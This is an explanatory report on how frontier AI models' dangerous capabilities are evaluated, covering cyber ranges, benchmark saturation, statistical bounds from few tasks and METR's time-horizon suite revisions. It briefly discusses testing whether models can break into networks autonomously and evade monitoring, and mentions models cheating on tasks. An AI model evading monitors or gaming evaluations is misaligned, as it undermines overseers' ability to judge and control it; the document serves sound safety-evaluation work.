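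Some omissions may make the range harder to break into than a real target. Zero Energy had no employees to deceive and none of the forgotten old systems that let intruders into real companies. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities* reports the NCSC's view that the simulated network may be more secure than many live ones. The NCSC's Peter Haigh warned against reading the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation, but he thought it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could break into some share of British company networks on their own.

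Evaluators have added some of the missing parts, usually one at a time. CyScenarioBench includes simulated employees, who vary in how easily they are fooled, and monitoring tools that react to an intruder. Sanz-Gómez and colleagues used contests with a live opponent, though in a game with fixed rules. FrontierCyber replaces invented targets with real products. For the next version of Zero Energy, AISI plans stronger barriers inside the network and separate tests for attacks that start outside it and attacks that start inside.

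The largest remaining gap is the lack of a skilled security team that notices the attack and fights back. In his 2025 talk, Ghanem said that a model's ability to avoid a monitoring system was probably the first thing he would want to check. AISI announced in April 2026 that it would build ranges with active monitoring and real-time responses to incidents. Zero Energy has automated protection but no real-time response, so the perfect scores on it don't show whether either model could have stayed hidden for 15 hours or even one hour.

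## Why several rungs can fall in one model generation

AISI's Zero Energy range went from unsolved to exhausted between GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, although a ladder should give warning one rung at a time. Public benchmarks have also saturated quickly, and they have longer records of scores.

### Two hard benchmarks

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of puzzle games without instructions, so players have to work out the rules and the goal themselves. Its developer, the ARC Prize Foundation, checked that people can solve every game. The foundation's paper, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), reports that the best AI model scored 0.5% at launch in March 2026. In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7%, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. Both results come from a deliberately minimal harness, the software that shows a model the game and passes on its moves. Among OpenAI's models, most of the rise came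 in one generation. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* notes that GPT-5.6 Sol had scored only 7.8%.

The scoring rule exaggerates the jump. For each level, it divides the human baseline's number of actions by the model's and squares the result. A model that takes three times as many actions as the baseline scores 11%, while one that takes 25% more than the baseline scores 64%. Later levels also count for more, so a model that completes only the first level of a five-level game can score at most 6.7%.

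FrontierMath Tier 4 has about 50 mathematics problems that take researchers hours or days. The best model solved 6.3% of them in July 2025, according to Wolf's *FrontierMath benchmark shows AI struggling with advanced mathematics* (2025). In May 2026 a Google system reached 48%, according to AgentWiki's *FrontierMath*. By September GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6%, according to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*, which cites OpenAI's launch table.

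That last score is for a revised version of the test. In June Epoch AI, which runs the benchmark, corrected 12 problems and removed 7 (*FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*). Every model's score then rose, and Claude Fable 5 led with about 88%, according to Digital Applied (2026). Some of the rise from 48% to 97.6% therefore came from the corrections, and GPT-6 Astra's lead over Fable 5 was only about ten points. Models went from solving almost none of the FrontierMath problems to solving almost all of them in 14 months, but this took several generations of models.

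Akhtar and colleagues found signs of saturation in 29 of 60 benchmarks. They divide the gap between the best and fifth-best scores by the statistical uncertainty in that gap to get *R*, then calculate an index, e^(−*R*²). The index is near 1 when the leading models are too close to separate, and 0.7 or above counts as high. If the best and fifth-best models score 90% and 88% on a 400-question test, *R* is about 0.2 and the index is 0.96. If the fifth model scored 80% instead, the index would be 0.45.

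Among benchmarks less than two years old, 43% were already saturated, compared with 55% of those more than five years old. But the index treats the best score so far as the ceiling, so a benchmark with five models stuck at 30% would also count as saturated. Some of the 29 benchmarks may still have plenty of room for higher scores.

### Rungs closer together than the jump

Suppose a suite has rungs at 1, 4 and 16 hours of human working time, and a model passes a rung if it succeeds at least half the time. METR's formula, with β set to 1 and logarithms to base 2, gives these success rates:

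| Model's time horizon | 1-hour rung | 4-hour rung | 16-hour rung |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 hour | 50% | 12% | 2% |
| 2.4 hours | 78% | 32% | 6% |
| 4 hours | 88% | 50% | 12% |
| 16 hours | 98% | 88% | 50% |

If the horizon rises from 1 hour to 16 hours between two rounds of testing, the upper two rungs fall together. If evaluators had also tested a model with a 4-hour horizon, they would have seen those rungs fall one at a time.

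The second row shows a 2.4-fold jump, the size METR measured between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5. That isn't enough for the new model to pass even the 4-hour rung. So if rungs are a factor of four apart, this explanation works only if the jump was unusually large or evaluators skipped some models. It is more plausible for ladders whose levels are closer together than their designers realised.

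A steeper curve makes the change more sudden. With β at 2, success on the 4-hour rung goes from 2% to 98%, and evaluators could hardly predict that jump from the first model's results.

### Errors that multiply

A small improvement at each step can make a large difference to the result of a long task. If a model completes each step with probability *p*, it completes a task of *n* steps with probability *p*ⁿ.

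| Steps in the task | 90% reliable per step | 98% reliable per step |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 8 | 43% | 85% |
| 16 | 19% | 72% |
| 32 | 3% | 52% |

With a pass mark of 50%, the first model fails all three rungs and the second passes all three, although their success rates on any single step differ by only eight percentage points.

The calculation assumes that all steps are equally hard, that failures are independent, and that one failure ends the attempt, though real agents can sometimes recover. If the 90% model noticed every failure and got one fresh try at the step, it would fail only 1% of steps and complete the 32-step task 72% of the time. Learning to check its work this reliably would help it more than the rise to 98%. Failures may also be far from independent, since GPT-5 either always passed or always failed most of METR's tasks near its horizon.

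Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today’s models* (2025) applies the same reasoning to mathematics. If a problem takes ten steps and a model gets each right half the time, it solves the problem about once in 1,000 attempts. Evaluators would need 709 attempts for an even chance of seeing a success. At 90% reliability per step, the model solves the problem 35% of the time. A model that scores zero can therefore be fairly close to succeeding.

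### One missing skill behind several failures

Tasks on different rungs may all depend on the same skill. A model that gains this skill may go from failing all of them to passing all of them, even if the tasks take humans very different amounts of time.

Later levels of an ARC-AGI-3 game are designed to combine ideas that the player learned on earlier ones, so a model that forgets what it has learned can't get far. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a game in which no leading model on the public leaderboard had got past the first level. When OpenAI let GPT-5.6 Sol keep its earlier reasoning and summarised long histories instead of cutting them off, the model solved all six levels. Apparently it could already handle the later levels, but its lack of memory had kept it from reaching them.

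ARC Prize found that once a leading model understands how a game works, it usually plays about as efficiently as a person. ARC Prize had expected models that could finish a game to still need many more moves than people, which would have produced middling scores. With few such scores, evaluators have little warning that a model is about to succeed.

The problem can affect every developer at once. In the study of FrontierMath's easier tiers, Epoch AI sorted its past runs into six groups, mostly by model. Of the 165 problems that had been solved at all, 140 had each been solved by at least two groups, so different models had much the same strengths. The main exception was ChatGPT Agent, which solved 14 problems that no other system had and was the only one that could search the web.

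A shared weakness also undermines the rule-out argument. In the invented ladder, Model A failed three rungs, and each failure seemed to be separate evidence for the conclusion. If the model failed all three because it lost track of long outputs, the failures are a single piece of evidence, which one fix could remove.

### New training methods

Occasionally a new way of training improves many abilities at once. For years, larger models and more training data brought little improvement on ARC-AGI-1, a set of grid puzzles from 2019. Then OpenAI's o1 and o3, early reasoning models that work through a problem at length before answering, did much better. Models without that method still did poorly on the puzzles in March 2026, according to *ARC-AGI-3*, so larger size alone had not been enough.

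Forecasts based on older models can miss such a change. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026), from LASR Labs, AISI and others, tested ways of predicting a new model's ability from how it solved easy tasks. The researchers calibrated their methods on models from the previous six months. The method that worked best overall underestimated the first reasoning models of early 2025.

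A long plateau is therefore poor evidence that models won't reach the next rung soon. Akhtar and colleagues note that when all the leading models are stuck at similar low scores on a benchmark, a change of method can make their scores diverge again. Evaluators could easily mistake the limits of one training method for a lasting limit on AI systems' dangerous capabilities.

### Bigger budgets and better harnesses

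Scores can also jump because evaluators change the test conditions. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* describes an experiment with Irregular on token budgets (tokens are the small units of text that a model reads and writes). AISI allowed up to 50 million tokens per attempt, and Irregular allowed 1,000 turns. Recent models made good use of budgets 10 to 50 times larger than usual, while older ones gained less. Models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million tokens to 50 million.

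In AISI's tests, each doubling of the token budget raised the success rate by about the same number of percentage points. In the institute's example, a model succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and 30% of the time with 50 million, or about 5.4 points per doubling over 4.6 doublings. A developer that tested only at the lower budget might wrongly conclude that the model was below its threshold.

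Each of the larger runs was affordable, costing AISI about $10 on average and at most $60, but reliable estimates require many tasks and several runs of each task. The samples were large enough to show the trend but too small to give precise success rates. AISI also cautions that the pattern may not hold outside cybersecurity, since METR's results suggest that extra tokens stop helping on some software tasks.

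Giving a model more attempts differs from giving it longer ones. When Epoch AI ran GPT-5 on the easier FrontierMath tiers 32 times, the share of problems it had solved at least once rose from 29% to 46%, but the first doubling of attempts added 5.4 percentage points and the last only 1.5. Epoch AI then gave the model 100 more attempts at each of ten problems it had never solved, and it failed every time.

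The harness can matter even more than the budget. ARC Prize ran GPT-6 Astra on the same ARC-AGI-3 games with two harnesses. The Standard harness keeps only the notes the model writes for itself. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condenses long histories.

| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
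| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

The best run with the Provider Adapter also cost less, at about $19,000 compared with $26,000 for the best Standard run. The higher score is the relevant one for danger testing because any customer can use the same settings. A developer that relied on the 62.7% would be breaking the elicitation premise.

Part of the rise on FrontierMath also came from how the models were run. Google's 48% was the score of a system that coordinates AI agents, while Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 19% by itself, according to AgentWiki. Epoch AI reports in *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* that it had also raised its token budget tenfold in November 2025 because models kept running out of tokens.

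Some harness gains are very narrow. On a variant of one ARC-AGI-3 game, a harness that researchers had built around a few public games raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1%. On another game, the model scored 0% with or without the harness.

### Published tasks in the training data

A model may pass a task because it has seen the answer, or thousands of similar tasks, during training. ARC-AGI tasks represent colours as numbers. *ARC-AGI-3* reports that Gemini 3 Deep Think used the right colour for each number in its reasoning, although the prompt didn't mention ARC-AGI or say which number stood for which colour. This suggests that the model had trained on plenty of public ARC material, but it doesn't show that the model had seen the private tasks used for scoring.

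Keeping tasks private gives only partial protection. Developers can generate millions of tasks in the same style, have a model solve them, check the answers automatically and train on the correct solutions. If the private tasks resemble the public ones closely enough, the model will do well on those too. For this reason, the ARC Prize Foundation made ARC-AGI-3's private games different in kind from its public ones. Akhtar and colleagues found no sign that private benchmarks saturate more slowly, though only 4 of the 60 benchmarks they studied were private.

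FrontierMath allows a direct check on whether leaked answers inflate scores. OpenAI has had access to 28 of the original 48 private Tier 4 problems, with solutions, while Epoch AI held back the other 20. According to Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*, GPT-5.4 Pro solved 25% of the problems OpenAI could see and 55% of those it couldn't. The difference isn't statistically significant, but leaked answers would produce the opposite pattern. On one problem, though, the model seems to have found a 2011 preprint that let it skip much of the intended work.

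### Telling the causes apart

An evaluator who sees several rungs fall at once can run a different check for each cause.

| Cause | Check | Would wider spacing help? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Rungs closer together than the jump | Test models in between, including partly trained versions, and see whether the rungs fall in order | Yes |
| Errors that multiply | Measure reliability at each step and look for small gains throughout | Yes, if the rungs differ enough in number of steps |
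| A shared missing skill | Find where failed attempts stop, then supply the missing help to the old model | No |
| A new training method | Look for a simultaneous rise on unrelated suites | Only with a very wide margin |
| A bigger budget or better harness | Run the old model under the new conditions | No |
| Published tasks | Write fresh tasks of the same difficulty and compare the scores | No |

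Rerunning the old model is a sensible first step because it requires no new tasks. On ARC-AGI-3, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% and GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7%. Both used the Standard harness, so a change of harness can't explain the rise.

A sudden improvement in everything doesn't fit the evidence well either. Epoch AI's *AI in math* reports scores of 162 for Sol and 166 for Astra on an index that combines many benchmarks. That 4-point gap is smaller than the one between Astra's own scores for mathematics (170) and software engineering (164). Such an index is also slow to reveal a change of pace. In simulations by Ho and colleagues, detecting a doubling in the rate of progress took two to three months.

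The most likely explanation seems to be that the rungs all required the same skill, which earlier models lacked. The Standard harness forces a model to rely on its own notes, and ARC Prize found Astra's notes unusually precise and compact. Sol's score on the public games also rose from 13.3% to 38.3% when OpenAI gave it a better memory. But outsiders can't rule out that OpenAI trained Astra on similar games.

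For FrontierMath, Epoch AI proposed checking whether gains come from problems that some model had solved at least once before. If they do, models have become more reliable at things they could already do. When GPT-5.4 came out, models had solved only 20 of the 48 private Tier 4 problems across all runs. Better reliability on those 20 could have raised the score to 42% at most, so the rest of the rise to 97.6% must have come from new abilities, better tools or the corrections to the test.

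Wider spacing works well where the rungs rise in difficulty along a single scale. If the rungs for the two models that completed 90% and 98% of steps were set at 8, 32 and 128 steps instead of 8, 16 and 32, the better model would still pass the first two. It would complete the 128-step rung only 8% of the time, which would leave the evaluators some headroom. They would also need to keep the warning rung far enough below the danger threshold to meet the spacing condition.

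Spacing doesn't help if a better memory is all a model needs to pass every rung. Evaluators would need some rungs that require other skills, and would have to test each model with the best memory and tools an attacker could give it.

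## How little a few tasks at the top can show

The top rung of a ladder often has only a handful of tasks because the hardest tasks cost the most to build. Google DeepMind's set of 50 cyber challenges had 12 in its hard tier, and Gemini 2.0 Flash solved none of them. The rule-out argument depends on failures like these.

### Failing every task

Suppose the tasks on a rung are a random sample of all tasks of that kind and difficulty, and a model would pass a share *p* of them. It fails any one task with probability 1 − *p*, and all *n* tasks with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which a clean sweep of failures would happen only 5% of the time:

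(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

For 12 tasks, 0.05^(1/12) is 0.78, so the bound is 22%. A model that can pass more than a fifth of all such tasks could therefore fail all 12 by chance.

| Tasks, all failed | Upper bound on the true pass rate |
| --- | --- |
| 1 | 95% |
| 5 | 45% |
| 12 | 22% |
| 30 | 10% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |

The bounds are optimistic if the tasks aren't a random sample. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, also assumes random sampling, treating the questions in a test as drawn from an unseen population of possible questions. But evaluators choose their tasks. In a note on the limits of its method, METR (2026) explains that it mostly builds tasks that models can't do yet but might manage in a year or two. If evaluators favour tasks that current models fail, a model's failure on every task is less surprising and less informative.

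Broken tasks also weaken the result, because nobody can pass them. If one of five failed tasks turns out to have a faulty scoring program, the upper bound based on the other four is 53%.

### Partial success

In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview completed AISI's The Last Ones range in 3 of 10 attempts. The exact 95% confidence interval for its success rate is 7% to 65%. If the true rate were 7%, the chance of three or more successes in ten attempts would be only 2.5%, and if it were 65%, the chance of three or fewer would be the same.

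A later version of the model succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts, up from 3 of 10 for the earlier version, but the difference isn't statistically significant. If the two versions were equally good and chance alone decided which got the nine successes, a split at least this uneven would occur 37% of the time (Fisher's exact test, *p* = 0.37).

The lack of a significant difference doesn't mean the later version is no better. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, warn that Fisher's test tends to be too cautious with small samples, and recommend a Bayesian comparison. Here, that comparison gives a 90% probability that the later version is better, assuming every success rate was equally plausible before the test. A developer that waited for a significant result before reacting would be treating a shortage of data as a sign of safety. Evaluators would need more than 40 attempts with each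 version to have an 80% chance of detecting a real rise in the success rate from 30% to 60%.

### More runs are not more tasks

All 20 attempts were at the same simulated network. They help show how reliably the models can complete that network, but provide little evidence about other networks. Evaluators face the same problem when they run a few tasks many times each.

The intraclass correlation, *ρ*, measures how similar the results of repeated runs on one task are. If *ρ* is 0, another run is as informative as a new task, and if it is 1, every run of a task gives the same result. For *m* runs per task, survey statisticians use the design effect:

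design effect = 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*

Dividing the number of runs by the design effect gives the equivalent number of independent observations. With six runs on each of five tasks and a *ρ* of 0.6, the design effect is 1 + 5 × 0.6 = 4, so the 30 runs are equivalent to 30/4 = 7.5 independent observations. Even 100 runs of each task would be equivalent to only 8.3, whereas running 30 different tasks once each would give 30.

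A *ρ* of 0.6 is realistic for tasks near the edge of a model's ability. GPT-5 always passed about a third of the METR tasks near its time horizon and always failed another third. If it had a 50% chance of passing each of the rest, *ρ* would be 0.67.

When a model fails all 30 runs, evaluators who treat the runs as independent would calculate an upper bound of 10% on its success rate. With 7.5 effective observations, the bound is about 33%.

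Different tasks can also overlap in what they test. Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, tested a small model on GSM-Symbolic, a benchmark that generates variants of school mathematics problems from templates. Across repeated draws of 100 problems, the score had a standard deviation of 2.7 percentage points when the problems came from 100 templates and 9.2 points when they came from only 10. The effect was much weaker on SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming tasks from 12 code repositories, where 40 tasks from two repositories gave a score about as precise as 26 tasks chosen at random. Evaluators therefore need to know both how many tasks are on a rung and how similar they are.

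### METR's longest tasks

METR's suite was running short of hard tasks by the first half of 2026. It contained 228 tasks in about 80 families, but only 31 would take people eight hours or more, and METR had measured human times for only five of those 31. The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos* reports that only five of the 228 would take 16 hours or more. Errors at the top of the suite affect an upper limit on the newest model's ability more than they affect the long-run trend.

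The table shows how METR's intervals changed as models approached the top. The first three rows use METR's January figures for the enlarged suite, from before it corrected its fitting procedure. The interval for Claude Opus 4.6 comes from *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026).

| Model | Time horizon | 95% interval | Upper end divided by estimate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
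| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1 hour | 32 minutes to 1 hour 46 minutes | 1.8 |
| GPT-5 | 3 hours 34 minutes | 1 hour 57 minutes to 8 hours | 2.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 hours 20 minutes | 2 hours 50 minutes to 12 hours 9 minutes | 2.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12 hours | 5 to 66 hours | 5.5 |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | At least 16 hours | 8.5 to 55 hours | At most 3.4 |

The lower end of the interval stays within a factor of about two and a half of the estimate throughout, while the upper end moves much further away. METR calculates the intervals by bootstrapping: it draws many new suites at random from the existing one, with repeats, and calculates the horizon for each. It draws task families first, then tasks within them, then runs of each task. Nearly every new suite includes plenty of shorter tasks that the model passes, which prevent a very low horizon, but only failures on long tasks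 can prevent a very high one.

Suppose a model's failures on long tasks all come from three of the 80 families. The chance that a redrawn suite includes none of the three is (77/80)^80, or 4.7%. The highest 2.5% of results determine the upper end of the interval, so it would come from suites where the model fails no long tasks and little else limits the estimate. Adding long tasks makes this less likely. When METR raised the number of tasks of eight hours or more from 14 to 31, the upper end for Opus 4.5 fell from 4.4 times the estimate to 2.3 times.

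Suppose a developer used the 40-hour threshold from the earlier calculation of rung spacing. The interval for Opus 4.5 is well below that threshold, but the intervals for Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview both include it, so the developer could not rule out the danger for either model. Mythos Preview has a longer estimated horizon than Opus 4.6, yet the upper end of its interval is lower, which suggests that these upper ends are unstable.

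### How small choices move the estimate

Near the top of the suite, the horizon depends heavily on the slope of METR's curve. Suppose a model passes 80% of two-hour tasks. The curve reaches 50% at about 10 hours if the slope β is 0.6 (using base-2 logarithms), but at nearly 14 hours if β is 0.5. A suite with many 10- to 20-hour tasks would show which curve was right.

The mistake that METR corrected in March affected this slope. METR's software penalised large values of β, a technique called regularisation, which made every curve slightly too shallow. This tended to lower the horizons of weak models and raise those of strong ones (METR, 2026). Correcting the mistake reduced recent models' horizons by up to 20%.

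Even very easy tasks can affect the slope. The curve predicts almost certain success on them, so an occasional failure pulls it towards a shallower fit, which moves the 50% point further out. METR tried counting every task under 15 minutes as a pass for Opus 4.6. This improved the model's results but lowered its horizon by a quarter. The review also tested several other changes:

| Analysis of Claude Opus 4.6 | Time horizon |
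| --- | --- |
| Standard method | 11 hours 59 minutes |
| All tasks under 15 minutes counted as passes | 9 hours |
| Adjusted for errors in the human times | 7 hours 38 minutes |
| Public tasks left out | 7 hours 11 minutes |
| Public tasks left out and human times adjusted | 5 hours 20 minutes |

Almost all of the drop from leaving out public tasks comes from a few AI research tasks, on which Opus 4.6 did far better than Opus 4.5. Anthropic told METR that it hadn't trained on these tasks, and METR thinks the scores are probably legitimate. METR sees the drop as an example of how strongly a few tasks can affect the result.

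A wrong estimate of how long a task takes humans can have a similar effect. METR finds that 80% of its estimated times are within a factor of four of the true time, so a task labelled as 20 hours might really take five. The longest labels are especially likely to be too high, because some tasks have them only because their times were overestimated. If a model passes a five-hour task with a 20-hour label, the pass counts as evidence of a much longer horizon than it should. METR's Joel Becker told Lee that adding or removing one task could have changed the estimate for Opus 4.6 from about 14.5 hours, its value before the correction, to 8 or 20. With so few long tasks, how METR scores runs in which a model cheated also matters.

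METR finds that reasonable alternative methods usually give a horizon within its published interval. It considers the choice of tasks a larger source of uncertainty than the choice of method. The adjustment for errors in the human times is especially rough, and METR can't rule out a true reduction of anywhere from 0% to 60%.

### Better intervals

The usual confidence interval for a score relies on a normal approximation, with a standard error of √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). Miller recommends standard errors of this general kind, and in the same paper suggests that new tests contain at least 1,000 questions. The formula is unreliable when the top rung has only a few tasks. If a model fails all 12 tasks, *p* and the standard error are both 0, so the interval has no width, which would imply complete certainty that the model can never pass.

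Bowyer and colleagues simulated tests with 3, 10, 30 and 100 questions. Even with 100 questions, 95% intervals contained the true score only 92.5% of the time. They recommend Bayesian intervals or the Wilson interval, an approximation, and consider exact intervals wider than necessary. But for a developer trying to rule out a danger, a bound that is somewhat too high is safer than one that is too low, so exact intervals seem a good default.

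A Bayesian interval can be narrower, but the analyst should check whether the extra precision comes from the test results or from the starting assumption. If the analyst assumes that every pass rate is equally likely, five failures out of five give an upper bound of 39% instead of 45%. If the analyst instead assumes that low pass rates are more likely, with an average of 10%, the same five failures give a bound of 19%, although no additional testing supports the lower figure. For this reason, Bowyer and colleagues start by treating all pass rates as equally likely.

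Hierarchical models account for repeated runs and related tasks. They give each task its own success rate and estimate both the overall average and how much the rates vary between tasks. In simulations with grouped questions, only the Bayesian version gave reliable intervals at every sample size Bowyer and colleagues tried. But when an AI model fails every run, the results give almost no information about how much its success rate varies between tasks, so the answer depends largely on the analyst's assumptions.

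Qiu estimates the correlation from earlier results. On SWE-bench Verified, Qiu used the results of 10 other systems to predict how much concentrating the tasks in a few repositories would increase the uncertainty for a typical new system. For two or more repositories, the prediction was within 3% of the measured increase. The alternative, resampling the evaluated tasks, produced 95% intervals that contained the true score only 53% of the time with two repositories, and never with one. Qiu's approach is harder to apply to a rung that no model has passed, because the earlier models failed everything too. Evaluators would have to use the correlation from a lower rung and hope that it applied.

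### Borrowing evidence from lower rungs

Pooling uses results from the whole ladder to estimate performance at the top, as METR's curve and item response theory do. It can work very well when the tasks resemble one another. *tinyBenchmarks* (2024) describes a way to predict a model's score on a broad knowledge test from 100 selected questions, less than 1% of the total, with an average error under two percentage points. One method it examines relies on patterns in how models answer, such that those that get certain questions right also tend to get certain others right. This method can fail when a new model doesn't follow those patterns, for example because it is specialised in a single field.

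Suppose a model passes 90% of one-hour tasks and 70% of four-hour tasks, and evaluators have tested both rungs thoroughly. A curve like METR's through those two points predicts that the model will pass 38% of 16-hour tasks. The top rung has five such tasks, and the model fails them all. If its true pass rate were 38%, it would fail all five about 9% of the time (0.62^5 ≈ 0.09). The failures are therefore compatible with the curve, but also with a true pass rate of 2%.

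Pooling would give a fairly narrow interval around a figure below 38%, because it combines the five failures with many results from the lower rungs. The interval is valid only if the success rate keeps falling along the same curve. The true rate could be far lower than the estimate if 16-hour tasks require a skill that shorter ones don't, such as keeping track of a plan over thousands of steps. It could also be higher if long tasks mostly repeat what the model can already do. Only five tasks test whether the curve holds, which is too few to tell.

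METR found some support for pooling across models. A version with one slope for all models best predicted results on task families left out of the fit. Those families were within the suite's range, however, and METR says the lack of tasks over 30 hours leaves the far end of the curve essentially unconstrained. A developer can reasonably use a pooled estimate to judge where a model probably stands, but shouldn't rely on it alone to rule out a danger.

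### How many tasks a decision requires

Evaluators can decide how many tasks a rung needs by first choosing the pass rate that would require stronger safeguards. If that rate is 20%, a model that fails all of 14 tasks is below it with 95% confidence. If it is 5%, the rung needs 59 tasks. The lower rate may be appropriate where attackers can try many times, because twenty independent attempts at a 5% success rate give a 64% chance of at least one success. Real attempts on the same target are often not fully independent.

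These numbers are minimums, because they are enough only if the model fails every task. A model with a true pass rate of 2% would pass at least one of 59 tasks about 70% of the time, and its developer could not then show that the rate was below 5%. To allow for one pass, the rung would need 93 tasks.

Comparing two models can take even more tasks. In one of Miller's examples, an evaluation needs 969 questions to have an 80% chance of detecting a three-point difference. Showing that a model is very reliable also takes many tasks. METR says that measuring the length of task a model completes 99% of the time would take about 300 highly diverse tasks in each range of lengths, close to the 299 in the formula for a 1% bound. Far fewer than 1% of those tasks could have errors, because the errors would look like failures by the model.

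METR is developing longer tasks, but paying experts to set human baselines for many of them would be expensive. Lee reports that METR pays programmers at least $50 an hour, so one person's attempt at a 160-hour task would cost at least $8,000. One attempt at each of 59 such tasks would cost at least $472,000, even if every programmer succeeded. Lee also doubts that METR could find enough experienced people willing to spend weeks on a single task.

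## Adding harder rungs to an existing suite

When a suite runs short of hard tasks, evaluators can add harder ones. METR published its original suite in March 2025 and has revised it twice, each time after about ten months. The first revision shifted the estimated time horizons of models that hadn't changed, which makes it difficult to compare scores from before and after.

### METR's two revisions

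Kwa and colleagues started with a suite that combined three sets of tasks. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* explains that the easiest set had 66 single-step tasks that take a software developer 1 to 30 seconds. The hardest, RE-Bench, had research problems on which most experts can make progress in eight hours. The third set was HCAST.

For version 1.1, released on 29 January 2026, METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and changed 53, leaving 102 of the original tasks unchanged. Of the changed tasks, 27 got a new definition, 13 got a new human completion time, and 13 got both. METR generally removed or changed a task because its description was confusing, its scoring program had errors, or a model could easily score well without doing the intended work.

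All 73 added tasks came from HCAST. METR had left them out of the original suite, and they later passed its quality checks, so this revision probably required little new task writing. The revision more than doubled the number of tasks that take humans eight hours or more, to 31, but the number of those with a measured human time fell from six to five, so most of the human times for the longest tasks are estimates. ErnestScribbler found that allowing for uncertainty in the human times across the suite widens the confidence intervals on models' horizons by 14%.

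METR re-ran 14 of the 33 models that had scores on the original suite. Of the others, some were no longer publicly available, some had been too far behind the leading models at release to affect the trend, and very old ones, such as GPT-2, would have needed major changes to the software that lets a model use tools.

The second revision came on 20 November 2026, when Kinniment and colleagues published new results for public models. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that METR had added tasks it estimates would take people far longer than those in the original suite, and more open-ended tasks that require judgement. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report in The Information that GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. Version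 1.1 couldn't have shown this, because METR considers that version's horizons above 16 hours unreliable.

Faisal also gives a doubling time of 3.6 months, or about 110 days. That is longer than version 1.1's 89 days for models since 2024, and almost the same as the original suite's 109 days. The longer time doesn't show that progress has slowed, because the tasks are different and the figures may cover different periods.

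### How new tasks change the ruler

The first revision shows how much a change of tasks can matter. These are METR's estimates for six models on both versions, in minutes:

| Model | Original suite | Version 1.1 | Change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 5.4 | 3.5 | −35% |
| GPT-4 (November 2023) | 8.5 | 3.6 | −57% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 60 | +7% |
| o3 | 94 | 121 | +29% |
| GPT-5 | 138 | 214 | +55% |
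| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 320 | +11% |

Horizon estimates fell for the weakest models and rose for the stronger ones, so the trend line became steeper. Between the first GPT-4 and GPT-5, released about 29 months apart, the horizon grew 26-fold on the original suite, doubling about every 6.2 months. On version 1.1, it grew 61-fold, doubling every 4.9 months. Across models released since 2024, the revision shortened the estimated doubling time from 109 days to 89.

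Changing the suite could affect a safety decision. Suppose a developer had promised to prepare stronger safeguards once a model reached a horizon of three hours. GPT-5 is below that level on the original suite and above it on version 1.1. A developer that changes its suite therefore needs to convert its thresholds to the new scale.

METR also changed the software that runs its tests, so it had to work out which change had moved the scores. It ran five models on the original tasks with both the old and new software. With the new software, o3's time horizon fell to 78 minutes and Opus 4.5's to 270. The version 1.1 figures in the table, which were also produced with the new software, are 55% higher for o3 and 19% higher for Opus 4.5. Some of that rise is chance, because models' results vary from run to run. On the new tasks, the old and new software gave nearly identical horizons for all three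 models METR tried, so it attributes only a small share of the overall change to the software.

Rating tasks by human time puts old and new tasks on the same scale, but human time captures only part of what makes a task hard for models. If the new two-hour tasks are easier for models than the old ones, a model's horizon rises even though the model hasn't changed. METR thinks the new tasks probably do come from a slightly different range of difficulty, because it had no strict rule for choosing them.

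### Linking old and new scales

Exam designers face the same problem whenever they write a new version of a test, and they solve it by keeping some questions from the old one. Suppose evaluators use item response theory to rate the difficulty of an old suite and a new one separately. Three tasks appear in both. Their difficulties are 1, 2 and 3 on the old scale and 0, 2 and 4 on the new scale, so the conversion is

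old difficulty = 0.5 × new difficulty + 1

A new task rated 6 would have been a 4 on the old scale. The same conversion works for the models' abilities. Real ratings don't match this neatly, so evaluators choose the two numbers that best fit the shared tasks. They can also link the scales through models tested on both suites, choosing the conversion that best matches each model's two ability estimates. Evaluators could use either method with version 1.1, because METR kept 102 tasks unchanged and re-ran 14 models.

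Linking through shared tasks fails if those tasks have become too easy. With the slope of 0.6 from the earlier example, a model with a 40-hour horizon passes 96% of one-hour tasks, and a model with an 80-hour horizon passes 98%. One-hour tasks hardly distinguish these two models, so they don't help much in placing them on the old scale. Old models don't help much in linking the hardest tasks either, because they fail almost all of them. The first GPT-4 would pass fewer than one in 200 tasks of 40 hours, and such uniform failure doesn't show how hard those tasks are. Evaluators have to connect the two ends through tasks and models in the middle, and each connection adds some error.

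A shared task must also be identical in both suites. The 53 tasks that METR changed can't safely serve as links, even though they kept their names. Published tasks are risky too, because a new model may have trained on them. It would then score higher on the shared tasks than its ability warrants, which would make the new tasks look harder by comparison than they are.

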